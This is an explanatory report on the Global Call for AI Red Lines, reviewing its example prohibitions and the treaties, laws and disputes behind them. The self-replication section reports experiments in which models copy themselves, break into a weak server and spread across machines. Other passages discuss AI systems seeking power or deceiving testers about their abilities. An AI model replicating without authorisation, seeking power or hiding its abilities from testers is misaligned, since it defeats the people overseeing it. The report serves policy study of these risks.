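# The example red lines of the Global Call for AI Red Lines

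## Where the examples came from, and how uses differ from behaviours (2018 to September 2025)

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on things that artificial intelligence (AI) must never do and things that people must never do with it. Three organisations launched it on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI policy; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN that morning. The Global Call's launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations,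 including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that the companies' chief executives did not.

The campaign defines a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The signatories want such lines in operation by the deadline, with robust enforcement. But the text they signed contains no prohibition. In its four short paragraphs, they describe dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of human control over AI, and then ask governments for an agreement.

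The examples appear in the frequently asked questions (FAQ) on the campaign's website. The organisers describe them as boundaries that can "command broad international consensus", but say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line. Scientists and diplomats are supposed to work out the exact definitions in talks. The organisers also warn that the FAQ may not capture every signatory's views. Signing the call therefore does not mean endorsing a ban on autonomous weapons or any other example on the list.

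### Why the signed text names no prohibitions

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the executive director of CeSIA and one of the lead organisers, explained the choice in online comments. He wrote that putting a specific red line into the statement would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure how to word the lines, and Segerie thought some candidate wordings were harmful on balance.

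The organisers also hesitated over the word "extinction" and left it out. Segerie wrote that most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed if extinction had been at the centre of the message. The text warns instead that people may lose meaningful human control, which means a person's real ability to understand, decide on and stop what a system does. Segerie regards that loss as the step before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early feedback from signatories suggested that policymakers find the idea of losing control easier to grasp.

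Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* criticises this caution in its title, objecting that the signatories left the hard part, the details, to governments. In an online exchange with Segerie, one critic asked how the call differed from any generic demand for regulation, and could see no natural threshold at which to draw a line.

Segerie replied that the call goes further than local laws and testing requirements because it asks for hard prohibitions agreed between states. He accepted that lines on AI behaviour have a grey area but denied that a threshold has to be natural. He argued that nuclear plants and aircraft have to stay under a fixed probability of catastrophe. His example was one in 10,000 per year, though he said the number could be ten times higher or lower as long as there was one. He said a technical body could set the equivalent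 numbers for AI outside the text of the treaty and update them as the science changes. He also made a simpler argument, which The Verge Today carried, that countries that cannot agree on what they want from AI can at least agree on what it must never do.

The reply works in principle, since a threshold set by convention can be as binding as a natural one, but it is weaker on timing. The call gave governments about fifteen months, and in November 2025 CeSIA's research agenda, *AI Red Lines*, still listed choosing the lines and drafting treaty language as work to be done. The agenda also includes a caution against drawing lines too early. OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Given the evidence at the time, it was reasonable to take great care with the next version, but trying to ban GPT-3-level models would, in hindsight, probably have been a mistake.

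### The eight examples at launch

The campaign has revised its list since the launch, and the list now has ten entries. Reports on the launch record the original eight (the launch list). Computerworld's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* quotes several of them, including the line on cyberattacks, which was then a single sentence. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* covers all eight and sorts them into four on uses and four on behaviours.

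| Example | What it would prohibit | Kind | Precedent the campaign cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Use | An understanding between the US and China |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability | Use | None |
| Mass surveillance | AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | A UNESCO recommendation that 193 states adopted |
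| Human impersonation | AI that deceives users into thinking they are dealing with a person | Use | None |
| Cyber malicious use | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | None |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that facilitates the development of such weapons | Behaviour | The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
| Autonomous self-replication | AI able to copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation | Behaviour | A consensus of Chinese and US scientists |
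| Termination principle | AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it | Behaviour | The Universal Guidelines for AI (2018) |

These precedents differ considerably in weight. The two weapons conventions are binding treaties, but they cover weapons, not software. The UNESCO text is a recommendation, and the US-China understanding is a position two heads of state took in 2024. The last two examples rest on non-binding statements by scientists, other experts and civil society groups.

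### Who a line binds, and when

The division between uses and behaviours is older than the campaign. It appears in *AI red lines*, a March 2025 World Economic Forum article by Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, and eight other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, develops it further, drawing on a three-part series by The Future Society. Two of the campaign's three organisers, CHAI and The Future Society, therefore contributed to the terms.

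A use-based line prohibits people and organisations from using an AI system in certain ways, and it binds whoever deploys or operates the system. A behaviour-based line prohibits the system itself from doing certain things, whoever asks. It binds the developer, who has to build the system to refuse even a direct order, and to keep refusing when users try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

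Surveillance can cross either a use-based or a behaviour-based line. Suppose a city connects its street cameras to software that recognises faces and follows every passer-by. The software might have lawful uses, but the city chose to use it on the whole population, so the city has crossed a use-based line and is responsible. Now suppose a homeowner asks an AI assistant to keep the house secure, and the assistant starts logging when the neighbours come and go. The owner's request was legitimate, but the assistant has crossed a behaviour-based line, and would have done so even if the owner had asked for the logging. Here the developer is responsible, because the fault is in the assistant's design. A single act can also cross both lines. If a city orders a general-purpose agent to track its residents and the agent complies, the city has misused the agent and the developer has failed to constrain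 it. The launch list includes surveillance only as a use.

The two kinds of line also need rules at different moments. Ex post rules punish violations after they happen, while ex ante rules set conditions a developer must satisfy before release. In the World Economic Forum article, use-based lines typically fall under ex post rules, like most limits on human conduct. This makes sense because a fine can deter a city or a company, and nobody can certify at the factory whether a camera system will be used to count cars or to follow dissidents. For behaviour-based lines, Russell and his co-authors propose a mixture that depends on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent. The ex ante part could include registration, licensing and certification. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given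 application in a given environment.

The OECD.AI explainer puts more emphasis on prevention, because fines and even criminal penalties may deal with some harms but cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control. Its model is nuclear power, where an operator must prove an extraordinarily low probability of failure before the plant runs, even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that meets the standard.

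This is a much heavier demand than the one-sentence examples suggest. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that the developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, probably cannot prove that their products will stay behind a given line. The models' inner workings are too opaque to support confident guarantees, and because the models learn largely by imitating human text, a successful analysis might well show that they would cross the line. The explainer accepts that such developers must therefore redesign their systems. Read strictly, a behaviour-based line that requires proof in advance could keep many existing models off the market, and a government that likes the wording of an example may not have agreed to that.

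The campaign does not always follow this distinction when it sorts its examples. It lists impersonation as a use, but the wording concerns systems that deceive users about what they are, which the World Economic Forum article treats as a behaviour. In the OECD.AI explainer, directing an AI system to pose as a particular person is a forbidden use, while a system claiming to be human is a forbidden behaviour. The campaign lists the lines on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as behaviours, but their wording bans "uncontrolled release" and "deployment", which are things that companies do. Negotiators would have to settle these cases, because the label determines who has to prove what, and whether they must prove it before or after release.

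### Three properties of a good line

Russell and his co-authors also say that an effective and enforceable line should ideally be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and universal. A clear line prohibits behaviour that is well defined and measurable. Crossing a line is obviously unacceptable if it does severe harm and plainly offends against shared norms. A universal line holds across contexts, places and times. They add that complying should take more than a simple filter on a model's output, since part of the purpose is to push developers towards better safety engineering.

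They then tried out nine sample red lines, without advocating any of them as law, and found that several fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation law has grey areas and varies between jurisdictions. The categories of people protected by discrimination law also vary between jurisdictions.

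Six of those nine samples have a counterpart on the launch list: self-replication, breaking into computer systems, weapons of mass destruction, physical attacks on people, impersonation and surveillance. The three without one are defamation, discrimination and the disclosure of private information. Two of these are the samples that the World Economic Forum article marks as varying from country to country, so leaving them out fits a campaign seeking broad consensus. The line on weapons of mass destruction stayed on the list although its threshold is unclear. Nobody defends terrorists having such weapons, and the campaign seems to have put agreement on the harm ahead of precision about the threshold. That choice explains much of the complaint that the examples have no clear trigger.

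### What the campaign left out of the Beijing statement

The closest predecessor of the behaviour-based examples is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. The statement came out of the second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and 24 experts signed it, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement from the research organisation FAR.AI. Many of the signatories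 later signed the Global Call, as Transformer noted.

The Beijing statement has five lines, all of them on behaviour:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people expressly approve and take part.
- **Power-seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapon development:** no system should make it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
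- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The scientists also went further than the Global Call on enforcement. They wanted governments to immediately register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to make access to global markets depend on a country's rules passing an international audit. Developers would carry the burden of proof, which they could meet through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

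The launch list keeps replication, weapons and cyberattacks in altered wording but omits power-seeking and deception. The explainer *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* uses power-seeking as its example of a line that is hard to define, which is a plausible reason for leaving it out. A testable line needs one boundary for what is definitely acceptable and another for what is definitely not, with a grey area between them that experts narrow case by case. For power-seeking, that grey area is very large. It is unclear, for example, whether a persuasive answer counts as gaining influence, or whether a system is seeking power when it acquires more computing power or faster access to information because a harmless task requires it. The explainer tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to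 achieve goals in future. An agent that rents a larger server for its user might also meet that definition, depending on how "substantially" is interpreted. Self-replication is easier to define because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

The loss of the deception line matters more than its place at the end of the Beijing list suggests, because it protects the other four. Rules meant to prevent harm in advance depend on tests, and a dangerous system can pass them if it can hide its abilities from the testers. The launch list bans impersonation, but that covers only deceiving users about whether they are talking to a machine. The signed text of the Global Call for AI Red Lines warns that some advanced systems have already shown deceptive behaviour, but none of the eight examples would prohibit a system from deceiving its developer or a regulator.

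## The launch examples on how people use AI: nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and impersonation

The campaign cites a precedent for only two of its four launch examples on how people use AI. Those two are nuclear command and mass surveillance, and both precedents are weaker than the campaign suggests.

### Nuclear command and control

The first red line would bar states from handing nuclear launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI systems. Nuclear command and control is the network of sensors, communications and procedures through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. The launch order is the last step, but AI could enter much earlier, for example in software that sorts satellite data and alerts officers if a missile is on its way.

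Much of the concern is about those earlier steps. Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's mission to the UN, told a forum in New York in November 2026 that fast AI analysis could leave leaders less time to deliberate and defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). If one side's software produces a warning and a recommended response within seconds, its leaders may feel they must act before the other side does. They also have to judge whether the software is working properly while guessing what their rival intends. Fausto accepted that AI might also help by identifying threats more accurately.

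The campaign describes the line as "a principle already agreed upon by the US and China", but the two countries have agreed only on launch authority. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement is one sentence in the summary of a meeting and does not cover warning systems or analysis. The two presidents set up no way to check that either side complies.

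France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made a broader promise in 2022, without China, to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and analysis that come before an order. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the later use of this wording. The US included it in the February 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI, then dropped it before the November launch because talks with allies had shown that the subject needed more discussion. It returned in 2024 in the non-binding action plan of an international summit on military AI. More than 60 countries, including Pakistan, endorsed that plan, but China did not, although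 it attended the summit. The campaign's phrase about "critical command-and-control decisions" is therefore closer to the 2022 wording than to anything Xi affirmed in Lima.

The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear powers to publish doctrines confirming that AI will not start a decision on nuclear use by itself. The resolution is not binding. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 states in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The US, France and the United Kingdom, which had written the broad formula of 2022, voted no, as did Russia, Israel and North Korea. No nuclear-weapon state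 voted in favour, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, so China must have abstained. Nuclear powers seem willing to describe their own policies but not to let other states dictate them.

Little had changed by December 2026. The campaign's FAQ mentions that Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI guardrails at a summit that year, but the only US-China nuclear commitment it cites is still the one from 2024. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference.

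The red line might not prevent the harm even if every nuclear power accepted it. Su and colleagues object that diplomacy has so far centred on keeping a "human in the loop", and they want states to settle how much control people must have and which uses of AI are off limits. A president with a few minutes to act on an attack warning that only a machine has checked would still count as a human in the loop. A rule against relying on AI as the only source of an attack warning might be more useful. But compliance would be difficult to check, because nuclear powers guard these systems closely and resolution 80/23 calls only for voluntary information that does not harm their security.

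Su and colleagues also describe a danger outside the command system. AI could help conventional forces find and hit mobile nuclear launchers, and a state that expects to lose its launchers has a reason to fire first. The campaign's red line would not cover that use.

### Lethal autonomous weapons

The second line would prohibit the deployment and use of weapon systems that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". Meaningful control means that a person decides on the attack and can still call it off, and clear accountability means that an identifiable person is responsible for the result. Suppose a commander sends out a drone with a search area and a description of enemy soldiers, and an hour later the drone picks out a man and kills him. No person chose him as the target, and if he turns out to be a farmer, a court may struggle to decide who is guilty.

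The wording does not forbid developing such weapons. It also does not cover a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because the gun's targets are not people. Whether it covers a drone that attacks tanks is less clear, since tanks have crews.

Supporters give two main reasons for the ban. Karim reported that at the same New York forum, the Italian member of parliament Laura Boldrini argued that a machine cannot tell a civilian from a combatant or an adult from a child. This argument will weaken if the software improves. The second reason is that there may be nobody to hold responsible for a weapon's mistakes, which would remain a problem even if the weapon were accurate. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this argument to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, warning that AI must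 not become "a convenient alibi" for escaping accountability.

The line's main weakness is that compliance is hard to verify. An operator who must approve every strike may rubber-stamp whatever the software proposes, and the log will show the same click as if the operator had thought about it. Time pressure encourages rubber-stamping, and so does automation bias, the tendency to treat automated outputs as objective or authoritative. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) names this bias as a general problem with AI. Inspecting the hardware would not help much, because a software setting may be the only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that does not.

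Negotiators could partly solve the problem by regulating things that leave a record, such as how many targets one operator may approve in an hour, or how long and over what area a weapon may search. These rules would make rubber-stamping harder, but armies would have to show their logs to somebody, which they are reluctant to do.

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution that encouraged work towards future negotiations. The US, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and China abstained. On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, renewed a joint appeal they had first made three years earlier. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they identified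 as machines autonomously targeting people. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reports that they asked for a mixture of bans and restrictions rather than a blanket prohibition. The two organisations had not confirmed any use of such weapons in battle, though activists say that drones capable of independent strikes have already reached a few conflict zones, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

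Their hopes rested on a conference in Geneva that November under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but gives the drafts in detail. Most states had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft offered only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".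 By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The conference therefore gave itself until 2028 to draft an instrument whose legal status is undecided. ABC News reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. For the Global Call, it clearly misses the deadline, because states have not agreed on a prohibition or on a duty to negotiate one. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. The campaign's FAQ cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which a group of smaller powers and civil society organisations secured without the largest military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might create a norm, but it would not bind the US or Russia unless they joined.

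### Mass surveillance and social scoring

The third line would prohibit using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them better or worse according to the score. Mass surveillance means watching a whole population without grounds to suspect the individuals in it. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, argues for banning both because they reduce people to objects of control. It also argues that the harm is inherent in their purpose, so better design cannot remove it.

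The campaign cites as precedent the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. The recommendation includes the sentence "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." This closely matches the campaign's red line, but UNESCO recommendations are not binding, and "should not" is weaker than a prohibition. China, which runs one of the largest camera networks in the world, was among the states that adopted the recommendation.

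The campaign also stresses that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted the text. The United States was not a member at the time. It left at the end of 2018 and rejoined in July 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026, which is also the Global Call's deadline.

The European Union's AI Act contains narrower bans that are legally binding. Since February 2025, it has prohibited social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from. It also forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim, stopping an imminent attack or locating a suspect in certain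 serious crimes. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act does not ban mass surveillance as such. Lighter rules apply when police search stored footage, and systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt. European governments were unwilling to give up these uses, even in the strictest general AI law of its time.

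They also point to the main difficulty with an absolute line. Global Partners Digital presents red lines as an application of existing human rights law, under which a state must show that a restriction on privacy is lawful, necessary and proportionate. But governments argue proportionality case by case, and a red line is supposed to rule out such arguments. A police force will say that its cameras are a proportionate response to terrorism. Negotiators would need a firmer definition of "mass" surveillance, perhaps based on whether a system identifies people who are not under suspicion.

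### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute with the US Department of War, the new name for the Department of Defense, over a $200 million contract. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department's spokesman said that it had no interest in either use, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines treats the refusal as a sign of progress, and notes that over 1,000 staff at Google and OpenAI called on their employers, in an open letter, to keep to the same limits.

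At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation.

Anthropic's limits were narrower than the campaign's red lines. The surveillance limit covered only people inside the United States. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable, and he accepted that the country might one day need them. The campaign's red lines would still apply if models improved. A supplier's terms also bind only its customers, and a government that dislikes them can look for another supplier.

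### Human impersonation

The fourth line would prohibit AI systems that mislead users into thinking they are a person and do not disclose what they are. Systems could still imitate people as long as users know they are machines, so a company could give its assistant a human name, a warm voice and a sense of humour. The line applies only to interactions, so it would not cover a fake video of a politician that people only watch.

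The first reason for disclosure is fraud, since a caller who sounds like a relative in trouble can get money from someone who would refuse an obvious machine. Manipulation is a broader worry, because people judge advice or flattery partly by who seems to be offering it. And if any stranger online might be software, people have reason to distrust the real people they meet there too.

The campaign cites no precedent for its red line on impersonation, which is odd because legislators have done more about impersonation than about autonomous weapons. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting crime. The Act set the duty to start on 2 August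 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving some providers more time to meet a related duty to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, but it did not propose changing the start date for the duty to tell users.

In the United States, the duty to disclose AI depends on the state. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026, it has also required operators of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to give clear notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. New York has required operators of AI companions since November 2025 to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Utah generally requires businesses to disclose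 their use of AI when a customer clearly asks.

Criminals will ignore all of these rules, so a disclosure duty does more to discipline legitimate companies than to stop fraud. It does give investigators an offence that is easier to prove than fraud, provided they can find the operator. The duty is harder to apply when a person and an AI system both contribute to a conversation. For example, a customer service agent may send replies that an AI system drafted, having read them carefully or barely at all, so that the customer is only nominally talking to a person. The campaign's wording does not settle whether the company must disclose that.

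Disclosure also offers limited protection against manipulation, since people can grow attached to a chatbot that they know is a machine. California's law on companion chatbots therefore requires operators to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, in addition to providing notices.

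## The launch examples on how AI systems behave: weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and shutdown

Three of the launch examples on AI behaviour concern harms that might be irreversible: a weapon that kills thousands, an AI system that spreads by itself, and one that nobody can switch off. The campaign greatly changed the fourth, on cyberattacks, when it revised its list.

### Weapons of mass destruction

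The campaign would ban the deployment of any AI that would "facilitate the development" of weapons of mass destruction, or that would breach the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The two treaties, in force since 1975 and 1997, prohibit states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and chemical weapons. Neither covers nuclear or radiological weapons, so they are a precedent for only part of the proposed ban. They also bind states, so it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to violate one.

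"Facilitate" sets a low threshold. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wrote that AI should not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design such weapons. Without "substantially", the red line could rule out a model that explains university chemistry. A higher threshold is hard to set because, as Russell and his co-authors noted, the value of advice depends on the user's intent and knowledge. The same answer about a virus may help a vaccine researcher, add nothing to what a weapons scientist knows and get a novice past an obstacle. Under the conventions, this problem is handled by considering the purpose, type and quantity of what a state holds, but a chatbot has only the question to go on. The explainer *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* would forbid detailed, actionable help to any "unauthorised user". That would let a licensed laboratory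 keep its access, but developers would have to check who their users are.

The effect on novices can at least be measured. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports on tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Non-experts using AI models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. Negotiators could base a threshold on tests like this, although turning a feasible protocol into a weapon would take further work.

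Companies currently set the thresholds. The campaign's FAQ cites ratings from 2025, when Anthropic rated the biological risk of its newest models as medium and OpenAI rated that of its own, also since replaced, as high. Each company wrote its own scale, so the two ratings may not describe different levels of danger, and the campaign acknowledges in its FAQ that the definitions need harmonising. Both companies released the models with safeguards, so a regulator applying the campaign's wording would have to decide whether a dangerous model with good safeguards still "facilitates" weapons development.

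The FAQ suggests that specialist bodies could draft the details. Its example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention and which, according to the campaign, "has begun developing a list" of AI misuse risks. That claim is slightly premature. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report by a working group of 15 experts, recommends that the organisation develop a list of misuse indicators and offers four candidates, such as unusual patterns of queries on chemistry platforms. The experts warned that AI could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals, and that inspectors who watch purchases of chemicals and equipment may see only part of the activity once customers can run automated laboratories remotely. The proposed indicators would help national authorities catch people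 who misuse AI but would not establish which models a company may not release, so they fit a use-based line better than the campaign's behaviour-based one.

Verification is the other difficulty. In the online discussion of the launch, a critic objected to the campaign citing the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, because the convention had no verification measures and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. The organisers replied that they knew this and had asked for enforcement and verification for that reason. They thought an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would already help a great deal, and offered to see whether they could add a caveat to the FAQ.

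The July 2026 version of the Global Call for AI Red Lines FAQ has no such caveat. It now cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The convention is a better precedent, but inspectors would find an AI model much harder to account for than drums of nerve agent, because a model is a set of files that its owner can copy in hours.

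### Self-replication

The next red line would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaign credits a consensus of Chinese and US scientists, meaning the IDAIS Beijing statement, which rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The campaign added "significantly", which exempts small improvements, and dropped "assistance", so people need only give permission, not take part. It also left out the statement's next sentence, which extends the ban to creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

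Both versions depend on what a system can do. A model could therefore cross the line if tests show that it can copy itself, even if it has never done so outside testing.

By that standard, some models may have crossed the red line before the campaign began. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, told two openly available models to replicate themselves on a local computer. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a live, separate copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in nine. The models already had access to the machine, so they did not have to break into it. In one failed trial, the system responded to a suspected technical conflict by closing the server that ran its own model, which switched the system off.

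Replicating across the internet takes more skills, including getting computing power. AISI split the problem into 86 tasks and found in 2025 that five leading models succeeded at many of them but did not pose a credible threat. The models struggled, for example, with the identity checks some providers run on new customers. AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed several of these skills improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

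The newer tests combined the steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed models to break into a deliberately weak server and install a working copy of an AI system on it. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Test | Model | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, own machine | Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 10 | 50% |
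| | Qwen2.5 72B | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Air and colleagues, weak server | Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| | GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |

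The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because their developers keep their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on company servers. In a separate run, one Qwen model spread through three further machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The targets had one flaw each and no further defences, so these rates are a poor guide to what would happen on a well-run network. The agents were also instructed to replicate, so the experiment measured whether models can do so, not whether they would try unprompted.

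In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be able to replicate on small devices within months. In its simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company that has signed the Global Call. Critics objected that the experiments ran the controlling model elsewhere and so did not show self-replication, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Their objection matters for the wording of a ban because devices that depend on one outside computer stop when someone unplugs it.

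The campaign says that companies have started to apply red lines on AI behaviour through their safety frameworks. But the two largest American developers have loosened their rules on replication. As Air and colleagues point out, Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Success rates in replication tests rose sharply over the same period.

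Another participant in the launch discussion thought the line was too broad because it could cover evolutionary algorithms, which engineers use to search for good designs. These algorithms repeatedly copy the best candidates with small changes, without anyone approving each copy. Someone else replied that this copying stays inside one program, which its operator can stop with a few commands, and is nothing like software that spreads through the internet.

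The reply is sensible, but the campaign's sentence doesn't include the distinction, which a technical definition could supply. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself, including its weights and code, onto other machines without human supervision. An evolutionary algorithm does not normally do this. Cloud software that starts extra copies of a model when demand rises is a closer case, and to exclude it, the operator's settings would have to count as authorisation.

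### Self-improvement and superintelligence

The authorisation clause has a larger effect on the other half of the line, which covers self-improvement. Few people would authorise a model to spread across strangers' computers, but AI companies have strong commercial reasons to let their models help build the next ones. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each generation of AI does the work that makes the next one more capable. If a company's managers approve this work, the models have human authorisation and the campaign's line does not apply, however little the staff contribute.

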